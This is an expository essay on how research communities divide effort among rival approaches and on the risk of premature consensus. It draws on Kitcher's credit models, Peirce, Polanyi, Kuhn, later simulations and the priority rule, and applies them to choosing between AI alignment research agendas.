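# Division of Cognitive Labour and the Danger of Premature Consensus in AI Alignment Research

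## How a research field can divide its effort

The division of cognitive labour is the way a research community spreads its people and resources over rival approaches to a problem, such as theories, methods or whole research programmes. Philosophers of science and economists have studied how such divisions come about, and when a field should stop comparing approaches and settle on one. The question has become practical in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them.

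The philosopher Philip Kitcher illustrated the difficulty in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) with a fable about chemistry. Many chemists want to know the structure of a certain molecule. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out bonding patterns, or they can guess and build toy models. All of them agree that a chemist who uses X-rays has the better chance of success, and all of them are rational, so they all use X-rays. They still haven't found the structure, and nobody has tried the models. If X-rays happen to be the wrong method for this molecule, the whole community fails.

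Some invented numbers show how large the loss can be. Suppose the community has a hundred chemists, and at most one of the two methods will reveal the molecule's structure. If all hundred use X-rays, the chance of success is 60%. If only eighty do, it falls to 58%, because the last twenty mostly repeat others' work. Those twenty would have a 20% chance of success if they built models instead. Moving them raises the community's chance from 60% to 78% without any chemist having to change their mind about which method is better.

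Kitcher used the case to distinguish individual rationality from community rationality. An individually rational scientist pursues the approach best supported by the evidence. A community is rational when its members are distributed across approaches in the way that gives the group the best chance of reaching its goal. Kitcher called this distribution the community optimum, and illustrated it by imagining a philosopher-monarch who sees the merits of every theory and can assign each scientist to work on any of them.

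Kitcher's other example concerns the choice between theories. In his telling, an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier at noon on 23 April 1787 lowers the support for the old phlogiston theory of combustion from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises the support for Lavoisier's new chemistry from 0.49 to 0.51. Every chemist changes sides on hearing the news, and each has followed the evidence correctly. But because the theories were so evenly matched, a monarch would have wanted some chemists working on each, both before and after the experiment.

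Kitcher answered the objection that support for a theory can't be measured exactly by arguing that ranges would create the same problem. A more serious objection is that reasonable scientists often disagree about which theory is ahead, so the unanimity in the fable never arises. Kitcher took no position on how common such disagreement is, but he claimed that a community can have reason to keep a minority working on a theory even when everyone could reasonably agree that it is the worse one. He pointed to the few geologists, above all Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the idea of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent.

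A field can agree about which theory is probably true and still divide its work, because scientists can pursue an approach without believing that it is correct. Kitcher took this distinction between belief and pursuit from the philosopher Larry Laudan, but he thought it left open why a scientist would pursue a theory that is less likely to be true. A lone inquirer who wants true beliefs has every reason to work on the most likely theory, since work on a false one tends to lead to more falsehoods. Scientists have a reason to work on the second-best theory only if they care about what the community will find out and know that others are already working on the best one. The distinction is still worth keeping, because the way a field divides its work determines which approaches get tested.

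Students of learning and of organisations describe much the same choice as one between exploration, which is trying less tested options, and exploitation, which is using the option that looks best now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) gives the example of a scientist who wants a better treatment for a disease. She can build on the dominant hypothesis about its causes or look for a new one. If a misleading early idea spreads fast, everyone may crowd onto it and drop the search. The result is premature consensus: agreement that ends work on a better approach before it has had a fair test. Lock-in can follow. It is a state in which a consensus is costly to leave even after the evidence has turned against it, because by then laboratories and careers depend on it. (Modellers often use the word more loosely, for the crowding itself.)

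Researchers who share a consensus can't easily tell whether it is premature. That depends on how well the abandoned approach would have done, and they stop collecting evidence about an approach once they abandon it.

### Peirce, Polanyi and Kuhn

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who worked for the United States Coast Survey, treated the division of research effort as a budgeting problem. His *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research* came out in 1879 (the journal *Operations Research* reprinted it in 1967), less than a decade after economists began to reason systematically about the gain from one more unit of spending. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)*, the note is the first known use of modern economic techniques on a problem about scientific knowledge. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, suggests it may be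 the earliest modern scientific work in all of economics.

Peirce stated the principle in another short text, *§23. Economy of Research* (online edition, 2004). As knowledge of a subject becomes more complete and precise, each further improvement is worth less and takes more resources, so every line of inquiry reaches a point beyond which more work is not worthwhile. A funder should therefore begin with the most rewarding study and continue it until further work there brings no more than the first work on some other study would. The funder should then support both, adding a third when it becomes equally worthwhile. In the chemists' case, adding people to the X-ray method stopped being the best use of effort well before the hundredth chemist joined.

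Peirce also considered results that can replace each other, so that having one makes the other less valuable. Each then deserves less work than it would get alone, though the total amount of work goes up. This is roughly the case for rival approaches to a single problem. When two results are useful only together, he advised pursuing both until the less profitable one yields almost nothing.

The rule works well only if the first people to join an approach contribute the most. Kitcher allowed for approaches that yield little until enough people work on them, and a funder who compared only what the first few workers would achieve would never start one of these. The rule also requires someone who can estimate the returns.

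Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, held that science does better when nobody is in charge of such estimates. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares research to a team assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Giving each helper an equal share of the pieces would be useless, because few pieces in any one share would fit together. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that whenever one places a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. A central director would limit the team to what one person can see. On Polanyi's account, scientists work like these helpers. Each chooses a problem in light of what the others have published, and together their choices organise the work efficiently without a central plan.

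The jigsaw comparison makes science look better than it is, because a jigsaw has one picture and a piece visibly fits or does not. Researchers on rival approaches may wait years for so clear a check, and even when they follow each other's work they can all pursue the same wrong approach. Polanyi knew that scientific opinion, which directs research through journals, appointments and grants, could be wrong. He observed that judging contributions by their plausibility and scientific value favours conformity, while valuing originality encourages dissent. He recalled that Lord Rayleigh had published experiments in 1947 in which hydrogen atoms seemed to transfer startling amounts of energy to a metal wire. Physicists could find no fault in the work but ignored it anyway, apparently without missing anything. Polanyi conceded that dismissing work in this way would sometimes hold back or even suppress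 original research of real merit, but he thought the risk was worth taking to keep out cranks.

Polanyi relied on the standards that scientists share, while the historian of science Thomas Kuhn was more interested in how much room those standards leave for disagreement. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn wrote that a good theory is accurate, consistent, broad in scope and simple, and leads to new findings. Scientists can accept all five criteria and still disagree about theories, because the criteria are imprecise and often conflict. The oxygen theory, for example, accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which supporters of phlogiston had hardly tried to explain. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory could not. The five criteria did not settle which success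 counted for more, so chemists had to decide for themselves.

Kuhn's example from astronomy bears more directly on when a field should settle on one theory. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It also conflicted with the accepted physics of the day, which required a stationary earth. Kepler worked on it for other reasons, including a kind of simplicity that most astronomers had no particular reason to value. Kuhn suggested that if everyone had judged the theory by accuracy alone, no one would have improved it and it might have been forgotten.

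Kuhn therefore thought the looseness of the criteria was useful. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he wrote that such differences of judgement may appear "an indispensable means of spreading the risk" that comes with any novelty. If every scientist applied one exact formula, all would move to a new theory at once or none would. Because they weigh the criteria differently, some adopt the new theory early while others keep working on the old one.

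Kitcher credited this essay with posing his problem, and his molecule case shows a gap in Kuhn's answer. The chemists in that case all agree, so disagreement cannot spread the risk. Even where scientists do disagree, nothing ensures that they do so in useful proportions. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, quoted in Viola's *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015), replied that real scientists do not always agree about the odds, and that this alone might keep a substantial variety of work going. The amount of variety will presumably differ from field to field, with less where people trained in the same few places. Kitcher himself suggested that the desire for personal credit could draw people away from a crowded approach, whatever they believe about its merits.

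### AI alignment and its agendas

Alignment researchers want AI systems to do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. They call their approaches agendas. Each agenda is a line of research with its own account of how researchers could make AI systems pursue intended goals, though none is yet a complete plan.

To train a model on feedback, developers have people rate its answers, or have another model rate them against written principles, and then adjust the model towards the answers that scored well. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise work that an unaided person could not check, for instance by having AI systems find faults in one another's answers. Interpretability researchers try to learn why a model behaves as it does by reading its internal computations. Proponents of automated alignment research hope to build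 AI systems that can do much of the field's work, with people checking the results. The theory of agents, often called agent foundations, is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions or accept correction. Other researchers aim to build systems with formal guarantees, which are proofs or calculated bounds showing that a system will stay within a stated specification.

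Alignment research differs from the chemists' case in two ways. Kitcher assumed that anyone can recognise a correct answer once a method produces it, but an alignment technique that works on present models may fail on stronger ones, so researchers can mistake a partial success for a solution. He also assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that his two methods would never both succeed, whereas several alignment agendas could succeed and help one another. A good tool for reading a model's computations would help people supervise the model, and either the tool or the supervision might supply something that automated researchers need. Peirce's remarks about replacement and combination therefore apply here, and how much work an agenda deserves depends partly on whether another agenda could replace it or would be useless without it.

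### Settling too early and never settling

A field that settles too early commits all its effort to one approach and stops exploring the rest. This mistake is slow to undo. As Viola stresses, switching methods takes scientists time and effort, so decisions about whom to train and hire determine much of the division of labour years in advance. A field that has abandoned an approach may have nobody left who knows how to work on it.

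Never reaching consensus also slows a field's progress. Kuhn described immature sciences in which rival schools have different procedures and even different basic assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, their members spend much of their energy arguing with other schools over fundamentals, and progress is difficult even within one school. Poor communication can do similar damage without any dispute, because when one group finds the better option, the others keep working for a long time without hearing of it.

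Viola treats Kuhn and the philosopher Imre Lakatos as having given opposite answers. Kuhn thought a science needs a single paradigm, a shared framework of problems and standards, before it can make steady progress. Lakatos wanted rival research programmes to start competing as early as possible and to keep competing. Viola grants that the contrast is sketchy, since Kuhn also valued the revolutions in which one paradigm replaces another. The contrast also does not fit easily with Kuhn's view that disagreement is a useful way to spread risk. Kuhn's views are compatible if disagreement helps while scientists are choosing between theories and a shared framework helps during the long period of detailed work afterwards. It is hard, though, to know when scientists should stop choosing and settle on a framework.

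Philosophers have studied this question mostly with formal models, either equations or computer simulations. They vary one feature of an imaginary community, such as how widely its members share results, and work out how that changes the community's chance of finding the better option. A model can show that a mechanism is enough to produce premature consensus under stated conditions, but not whether real fields meet those conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosophers' simulations as highly idealised.

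Laboratory experiments replace the imaginary agents with people, who work in groups on a problem whose best answer the experimenter knows. They give good evidence of cause and effect in human behaviour, although they last hours instead of decades and the participants have little at stake. Records of publications, grants and careers cover real science at full scale, but it is easier to find patterns in them than causes, and they contain almost no trace of research that nobody did. Historical cases show in detail how a consensus formed and what broke it, but they are a biased sample because historians write more about dissenters who proved right than about the many who were wrong.

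## Kitcher's model of credit and the division of labour

The chemists all used X-rays and failed because each of them followed the evidence. Kitcher used their case in a model simple enough to work through by hand. He worked out how a monarch would have divided them between methods, and then whether chemists who wanted only a prize would come closer to that division than chemists who wanted only the truth.

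It rests on return functions. A return function gives the chance that a method succeeds for each number of people working on it. Kitcher required that this chance be zero when nobody uses the method, rise with every extra worker, and level off at a ceiling, which is what the method could achieve with unlimited effort. (He noted one exception: a crowd of field observers may disturb the animals they have come to watch.) In his simpler version, the chance of success with n workers is

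P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the ceiling and k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. If k is 0.1, the first worker achieves about a tenth of what the method could ever achieve. Each further worker closes the same fraction of the remaining distance, and so adds a little less than the one before.

### The best split

Suppose that N chemists are available, that X-rays (method I) have the ceiling p₁, and that model-building (method II) has the lower ceiling p₂. Kitcher assumed that at most one of the methods can succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two return functions. That sum is largest when one more worker would add the same amount to either method:

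p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N−n))

Solving for n gives the best number of people for method I:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If the answer is N or more, everyone should use method I. The monarch should therefore divide the workforce whenever

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

Dividing labour is more likely to be worthwhile when the community is large, when the methods respond quickly to added workers, and when their ceilings are close together. A short deadline would lower k, because each worker would get less done in time.

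To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a community has 20 researchers, k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3. The left side of the condition is 0.69 and the right side is 2, so the community should divide. The formula gives n = 13.5, and 13 is very slightly better than 14. With 13 researchers on method I and 7 on method II, the community's chance of success is 0.588, compared with 0.519 if all 20 work on method I. At this level of responsiveness, the first seven researchers should work on method I, but an eighth would add more to the chance of success by starting on method II.

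### What prize-seekers do

Kitcher next imagined a neighbouring country whose chemists are "ruthless egoists". They care only about a prize for finding the structure, and everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Choosing a method is then like buying a ticket in a lottery. A chemist's chance of winning is the chance that the method succeeds, divided by the number of people using it. With n people on method I, one of them gains by switching if

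P₂(N − n + 1) / (N − n + 1) > P₁(n) / n

In Kitcher's model, crowding drives scientists away from a research approach. Kitcher took the idea partly from the biologist R. A. Fisher, who had similarly argued that the two sexes stay about equally common because parents gain by having offspring of whichever sex is scarce.

A division is stable if nobody on either method would gain by switching. It also has to be attainable, meaning that a community which starts from any other division will move towards it one switch at a time. For the return function above, Kitcher found a stable and attainable division close to

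n* = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂)

so that the number of people on each method is proportional to its ceiling. This holds only if k is large and p₂ is not too small. In a footnote he made the requirement exact: e^(−kp₂N/(p₁+p₂)) must be much smaller than 1.

In the illustration it is 0.51, so the approximation fails. The approximation would put about 13 people on method I, which happens to be the best number, but the switching rule stops with 18 on method I and 2 on the other. With that split, the community's chance of success is 0.555, so the desire for credit closes only about half the gap between 0.519 and 0.588. If the methods responded ten times as fast, it would close nearly all of the gap.

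| | Split when k = 0.1 | Chance | Split when k = 1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 20 and 0 | 0.519 | 20 and 0 | 0.600 |
| Everyone seeks the prize | 18 and 2 | 0.555 | 14 and 6 | 0.899 |
| Community optimum | 13 and 7 | 0.588 | 10 and 10 | 0.900 |

Prize-seekers stop switching to method II too early because they compare average shares, whereas the monarch compares what one more person would add to the community's chance of success. When 18 people use method I, each has a 2.8% chance of the prize, and switching to method II would cut that to 2.6%. Yet the eighteenth person adds only 1.0 percentage points to the community's chance, and would add 2.3 as the third person on method II. Most of that person's chance of the prize on method I is taken from the other 17.

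Researchers who wanted the community to succeed, and did not mind who succeeded, would do better than the prize-seekers. They would compare the same quantities as the monarch and divide themselves 13 and 7. Kitcher declined to define rationality this way because it would hide how much altruism the solution needs. He wanted to know what "imperfectly altruistic people" could manage. He therefore claims only that ambition can do better than a pure concern for following the best method, and that under some conditions it comes very close to the best possible division.

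### Methods that need a critical mass

So far the first worker on a method has always been the most productive. Kitcher thought this might be quite unrealistic, and borrowed a second return function from the mathematics of population growth. Its curve is S-shaped: success is slow to come at first, speeds up once enough people have joined, and then levels off. For n below kN,

P(n) = p(3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N²

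and from kN workers upwards the chance stays at the ceiling p. The letter k has changed its meaning here. It is now the share of the whole community that a method needs to reach its full potential, so a small k means a responsive method.

If k is below one half, the community has enough people to bring both methods to their ceilings, so it should divide. If k is between one half and one, the community can bring only one method to its ceiling, but Kitcher showed that it may still do better to leave both somewhat short. This is because the last few workers on a nearly full method add almost nothing, while they may add a lot to a rival in the steep part of its curve. Once k reaches one, the whole community is barely enough for a single method, so everyone should work on the better one.

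The prize can now keep everyone on the same method, which it could not do before. Suppose a hundred chemists are working on the problem, and each method needs thirty people to reach its maximum chance of success, again 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model building. If all hundred use X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who left to build models alone would have a chance of about 0.1%, so nobody leaves, even though dividing the community would raise its chance of success from 60% to 90%. Kitcher concluded that in a large community self-interest can produce the same bad result as individual rationality.

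Kitcher suggested that laboratory heads could solve this problem, because their students and staff move with them. In the same example, a group of seven would still lose slightly by switching, but a group of eight would gain, since each member's chance would rise to 0.66%. Individual chemists would then gain by following, one after another, until 33 people were building models and both methods had reached their ceilings. A laboratory of thirty could bring the second method to its ceiling on its own. He concluded that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible.

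The same power can also end a minority approach. If a large group leaves for an outside reason, such as a new grant, the people who remain may be too few to make the approach worth their while, in which case they will leave too. The number of researchers in a small programme is therefore a poor guide to how secure it is unless one also knows how many of them answer to the same person.

### Choosing between theories

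Kitcher's fable about phlogiston concerned theories, which are harder to model than methods. A chemist who has found the right structure can show that it is right, but a theory that looks better after ten years of work might still be false. Kitcher handled this by simplifying the choice to two rival theories, one of which is true. The first is true with probability q₁ and the second with a slightly lower probability q₂, and both face unsolved problems. At some later "time of reckoning", the community looks back at what it has achieved.

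Kitcher valued the result at u₁ if everyone has worked on the true theory and at −u₁ if everyone has worked on the false one, because he counted that effort as wasted. A divided community earns u₂, which is less than u₁ because some of its members were working on the false theory. It earns this only if the true theory overcomes its problems and its rival, after a fair trial, does not. If neither theory wins, the result is worth nothing.

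Let p be the chance that the true theory overcomes its problems when it has enough workers. If there are enough people to give both theories a full trial, a divided community can expect p·u₂, whichever theory is true. A united one can expect q₁u₁ − q₂u₁. Division is therefore better when

p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

With Kitcher's figures of 0.51 and 0.49, the probabilities differ by only 0.02. If p is one half, dividing the community is better even when its success is worth a twentieth of a united community's. At 0.75 and 0.25, with the same p, dividing is never better, since u₂ would have to be larger than u₁. The argument supports pursuing both theories while their probabilities are close, and gives much less support to pursuing a theory that is far less probable than its rival.

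The case for division also depends heavily on how bad a false consensus is. If working on the wrong theory left the community where it started, with a value of zero, a united community could expect q₁u₁. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and p at one half, it would do better than a divided one, even though the theories are almost equally probable. Kitcher said readers could adjust the values to suit their own views. In alignment, where people may deploy a powerful system because they trust a method, a false consensus could plausibly be much worse than an unresolved dispute, which strengthens the case for division.

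Credit can help here as well. Kitcher supposed that scientists want posterity to remember them as early champions of the theory that won. If the community is already divided, and neither theory needs too large a share of the workforce, the scientists settle in proportion to the theories' probabilities, with 51 chemists in every hundred working on one theory and 49 on the other.

In this version of the model, a false theory cannot win, because Kitcher assumed that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true. He admitted that ingenious supporters can keep a false theory looking plausible. He reported that his first attempts at a more realistic version often gave similar answers, but he left the algebra out of the paper.

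### If both methods can succeed

Kitcher expected similar conclusions without the assumption that at most one method can succeed. Dividing the community does still help without it, but much less. If the two methods in the example with 20 researchers succeed or fail independently, the best split moves from 13 and 7 to 16 and 4. This split raises the community's chance of success from 0.519 to 0.530, a gain of just over one percentage point instead of almost seven.

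Diversification helps most when one approach is likely to work in the cases where the other fails. Two approaches that depend on the same hidden condition give less protection than independent ones. A field that wants this protection therefore has to examine why its approaches might fail, since ten agendas with a common weak point may offer little more protection than one.

### If success is hard to recognise, or someone else decides

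The prize spreads scientists across projects only because everyone will recognise the right answer when it comes. Viola describes a later argument by the philosopher Michael Strevens about fields where nobody can measure success objectively for years. Scientists in these fields depend on their peers to judge their work, so a project's popularity attracts them instead of putting them off. They avoid unpopular projects because sceptical colleagues may undervalue the results and funders may withdraw before the work has had time to succeed.

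Scientists are also not the only people who decide how research is divided. Alvin Goldman, whom Viola quotes, found it odd that Kitcher moved from an imaginary monarch to individual choice without mentioning funding agencies. Viola cites the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission funded to simulate a brain on computers. In July 2014 almost 800 European scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider how it divided the money, because they thought the simulation was premature and feared for research on higher mental functions. The choice resembles the one between toy models and X-rays, but a single funder had a large part in making it. A funder can correct a bad division of labour more easily than scattered individuals can, but it can also impose one.

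### What researchers know about one another

Kitcher's prize-seekers know every method's return function and exactly how many people use each one. He defended this as the kind of idealisation philosophers already make when they assign exact probabilities to theories. He thought real scientists have a rough sense that a method has too many people or too few.

In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested how much depends on this knowledge. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with equal ceilings and equal rewards, one of which needed more people to reach its ceiling. Each scientist earned credit in proportion to how much they added to a project's chance of success, one of the reward schemes Strevens had compared. Well-informed scientists reach the optimum under this scheme, so any failure to reach it comes from missing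 information, not the incentives.

The two philosophers placed the scientists at random on a map of 35 by 35 units whose opposite edges join up. Distance on the map represented how hard it is to stay in touch. Scientists could see only the colleagues within a certain radius. Over ten rounds, they took turns choosing the project from which they expected the most credit. When everyone could see everyone else, at a radius of about 24, they divided themselves correctly, with a majority on the harder project. At a radius of 12, which covers a little over a third of the map, most chose the easier project. Below a radius of 7, which covers about an eighth of the map, nobody worked on the harder one.

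The reason follows from Kitcher's condition for dividing the workforce. A small community should concentrate on one project, and a scientist who can see only sixty colleagues chooses as if there were only sixty. When five hundred scientists all reason this way, too many of them choose the easier project. The thresholds depend on how densely the scientists fill the map.

The scientists in the simulation are rather naive, since they don't use the colleagues they see as a sample to estimate what the whole field is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg replied that such a sample would be biased, because people mostly talk to others who work on similar things, and that few scientists know how large their field is. Not knowing the field's size seems less of a problem in a small field that publishes surveys of its members and funding, but the sampling bias applies to small and large fields alike.

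In another set of runs, everyone could see everyone else, but the scientists disagreed about how hard the projects were, though their estimates were correct on average. With little disagreement, 1% of them ended up on the wrong project, rising to 2.5% and then 7% as their estimates spread out. When one project was much easier than the other, the highest figure was almost 12%. With 500 scientists, the error always favoured the easier project. With 50, it favoured the harder one, and about 17% were misplaced even at the lowest level of disagreement.

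These percentages measure how many people are on the wrong project, and the resulting harm may be much smaller. Under Muldoon and Weisberg's formula, the optimum in the main case has about 290 people on the harder project, which brings its chance of success very close to the maximum. Removing 35 of them, or 7% of the community, lowers that chance by less than half a percentage point. Disagreement about difficulty did little damage here, but ignorance of what others were doing was far more serious because it could leave a project with nobody working on it.

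When Muldoon and Weisberg combined the two kinds of error, a moderately restricted view made the division of labour worse than either error did alone. The division improved again when the view was narrower still, at radii between 9 and 5, because some scientists wrongly believed that the harder project was easy, which offset the general rush to the other one. This resembles Kuhn's idea that differences of judgement spread risk, except that here the risk was spread by luck.

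Muldoon and Weisberg concluded that models like Kitcher's cannot explain how real communities divide their work. In a survey of the field, *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg (2010) took the more generous view that the models give clear results when the list of projects is fixed and everyone knows the incentives, the return functions and what other people are doing. On that reading, the simulations suggest that a field where researchers don't know what others are doing could easily remedy this by publishing who is working on what.

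### When approaches have different standards

Kitcher's chemists also share a problem, agree on what would solve it, and value the same prize. In *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, De Langhe and Greiff (2010) called this shared understanding a standard and argued that a field may contain several. Scientists who share a standard compete for credit, as in Kitcher's model. But they also want others to join them, and scientists choosing between standards are drawn to the larger group, because it offers more collaborators, more readers and a bigger prize.

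Economists had studied the same effect in technology, for example in the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats. De Langhe and Greiff adapted one of their models. Each scientist has a taste for each standard, a random number between 0 and 1. In every period the scientist contributes to the standard with the highest value of

taste + c × (the standard's share of recent output)

The number c measures how much scientists care about the size of the group. Contributions raise a standard's share, which attracts more contributions in the next period.

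The simulations had 1,000 scientists and five standards. When c was zero, the standards stayed about equal in size. As c rose, one pulled ahead, and small initial differences determined which. De Langhe and Greiff then let scientists die and had newcomers make their first contribution to a standard chosen at random, with larger standards more likely to be chosen. Consensus now formed and dissolved without any new evidence. In a typical run with c at 0.75, the leading standard grew to more than 40% of the community around period 100 and later lost its lead.

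When c was 1 or more, all the scientists eventually adopted one standard and stayed with it. Once a standard has all the output, it gets a bonus of at least 1, and no scientist can prefer a rival by more than that, so even newcomers with a strong preference for another standard conform. De Langhe and Greiff also ran a version in which scientists became attached to the standard they had worked on. In runs with 500 scientists, this attachment delayed lock-in from about 66 periods to between 390 and 520, but did not prevent it.

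They concluded that scientists pursuing their own interests will not divide their labour well when several standards compete. They recommended making it easier to move between standards, above all by teaching students about more than the dominant one. This follows less directly from their model than it might seem, because no standard in it is better than any other. The simulations show how a community can converge on one standard for no good reason, but not that it misses anything by doing so. The number of standards is also fixed, so nobody can leave the dominant one by starting another.

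A later model removes that limit. In *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014), a theory becomes more rewarding as more people work on it, but less rewarding as their contributions pile up and use up the interesting questions. Scientists can always start a new theory, which has a fixed value of 1. The value of contributing to an existing theory is roughly

(current number of workers)^α / (all contributions so far)

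where α measures the benefit of working together. The number of workers can't exceed the size of the community, while past contributions keep growing, so every theory eventually becomes less attractive than a new one. Theories rise, stagnate and decline, and no lock-in is permanent.

The decline takes longer in larger communities. If α is 2.5, a value used in the paper, and everyone works on one theory from the start, a community of ten takes about 32 rounds to use up that theory's advantage over a new one. A community of a thousand takes more than 31,000. Some scientists would try something new before then, since the model includes chance, but for most of that time they would earn less than the colleagues who stayed.

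## The priority rule and how scientific rewards go wrong

Kitcher's chemists competed for a single prize. He assumed that at most one method could succeed, so he never had to decide what a second discoverer should receive. In real science, separate teams often make the same discovery, and even reserved scientists then fight fiercely over who was first. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain these fights by a norm now known as the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first.

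Rubin and Schneider (2021) report in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that Merton thought scientists regard a discovery as the property of the first person to make it, so a rival's claim feels like theft. The discoverer is rewarded with prestige, which may come as a Nobel Prize, membership of an academy, a place in the history books or having the discovery named after them. Other scientists often join the discoverer in protesting if they think the wrong person has received the prestige.

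The priority rule, as Strevens described it, has two parts. Scientists earn credit for what they achieve, regardless of effort or talent, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement. A team that finishes a week late gets nothing, though it may have worked just as hard. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens explained this harsh rule as a way to distribute scientists across research programmes. A second discovery of the same fact usually brings society little further benefit, so giving no credit for it steers scientists towards work that does. He also thought it "plainly fair" to reward scientists in proportion to what they contribute to society.

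### Paying for effort, contribution or priority

Suppose scientists can choose between two programmes, one more likely to succeed than the other. Rewarding them for effort or talent, regardless of results, would protect them from bad luck. But they would get the same reward on either programme, so nobody would have a reason to leave the more promising one.

Another scheme, which Strevens called Marge and Muldoon and Weisberg simulated, rewards each scientist according to how much they add to their programme's chance of success. Scientists therefore move to whichever programme gains more from an extra person. This maximises the expected number of successes, which is the right goal if the value of one programme's success doesn't depend on whether the other succeeds too.

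If both programmes would lead to the same discovery, a second success adds nothing, so the goal becomes maximising the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose the stronger programme has a 60% chance of success, the weaker has a 30% chance, and the two are independent. Someone who could raise either programme's chance by one percentage point would add 0.7 points to the community's chance of making the discovery by joining the stronger programme, because the weaker one fails 70% of the time. Joining the weaker programme would add only 0.4 points, because the stronger one fails 40% of the time. Marge rewards both contributions equally, so it leaves too many people on the weaker programme.

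Strevens's third scheme, Priority, partly corrects the error by paying only the first programme to succeed. Suppose that when both programmes succeed, each is equally likely to finish first. An extra success then wins the prize 85% of the time if it comes from the stronger programme and 70% of the time if it comes from the weaker. Priority therefore favours the stronger programme, but by less than it should. The preference grows if the stronger programme is also faster. With these chances of success, it is about right when the stronger programme would finish first in 78% of the cases where both succeed.

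Rubin and Schneider's example allows the schemes to be compared for a whole community of 100 scientists with two independent programmes. With n people, the stronger programme succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) and the weaker with probability n/(n + 50). If every scheme rewards scientists for what they personally add to their programme's chance of earning a reward, the scientists settle between the programmes as follows.

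| | Stronger and weaker programme | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins the stronger programme | 100 and 0 | 0.909 |
| Marge | 39 and 61 | 0.908 |
| Priority, either programme equally likely to be first | 43 and 57 | 0.912 |
| Priority, stronger programme always first | 82 and 18 | 0.920 |
| Community optimum | 70 and 30 | 0.922 |

Marge diversifies so much here that the community would do very slightly better with no diversity at all. Marge would still be the best scheme if every success had its own value, since it produces 1.35 successes on average, compared with 1.25 for the 70–30 split. Priority moves people in the right direction, but how far it moves them depends on which programme is faster, and it can overshoot. This fits a modest version of Strevens's claim, that the rule gets the distribution roughly right. The gains are also small, with 1.4 percentage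 points between the best and worst rows, because in this example the stronger programme would probably succeed anyway.

### Competing teams can be too similar

These calculations take the list of programmes as given, but scientists also choose how similar their projects are to everyone else's. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin studied that choice in *The simple economics of research portfolios*. Earlier work by Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz had treated rival strategies as perfectly correlated, so that they succeed or fail together. Dasgupta and Maskin found this as unsatisfactory as the opposite extreme. They argued that competition for a prize leads teams to choose projects that are too similar.

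Suppose two teams compete for one prize, and each is equally likely to win it if both succeed. A team's chance of the prize is its own chance of success minus half the chance that both succeed. The community's chance of a discovery is the sum of the teams' chances of success minus the full chance that both succeed. A team that lowers the chance that both succeed by making its project more distinctive therefore receives only half of the resulting benefit, but bears the full loss if the unusual project is less likely to work.

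Suppose, with invented numbers, that both teams use much the same method. Each has a 60% chance of success, and there is a 50% chance that both succeed. The community then has a 70% chance of making the discovery, and each team has a 35% chance of winning the prize. One team could switch to a method that has a 48% chance of success but overlaps less with its rival's, so that the chance of both succeeding falls to 28%. Switching would raise the community's chance of making the discovery to 80% but lower that team's chance of the prize to 34%, so the team keeps its original method.

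Strevens held that the priority rule responds well to the correlation between programmes. In this example it does reward being different, but not enough. Dasgupta and Maskin noted that governments can influence how much research runs in parallel, either directly through public funds or by changing the rewards, for example through the length of patents. A funder who wants variety may need to pay extra for it.

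### Credit depends on what colleagues notice

In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens examined ways his own account could fail. When the priority rule works well, he wrote, scientists explore promising new ideas, ignore unpromising ones and leave fashionable ideas that have attracted too many people. The fields that Viola discusses, where success is hard to measure, are an exception. A scientist who is twice as likely to succeed on an unpopular approach would still do better on the popular one if colleagues there were three times as likely to believe the result.

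Even a discovery that everyone would accept earns no credit if nobody hears of it. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but few physicists noticed. John Bell found the flaw again in the 1960s, when he could illustrate it with a working theory of the kind von Neumann had ruled out, and he got the credit. Rubin and Schneider use the case to argue that individual scientists, not a committee, award prestige under the priority rule. Each scientist credits whoever they first hear about, and prestige goes to the person most of them name.

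They simulated this process in networks of 100 scientists. Each newcomer formed links with four others and was more likely to choose people who already had many links, so the oldest members tended to be the best connected. Two scientists then made the same discovery at the same time. One by one, the others heard about it from the nearest person who already had an opinion, and credited whichever discoverer that person credited. A discoverer won the prestige if two thirds of the community credited them. Older members won more often, even though their work was no better.

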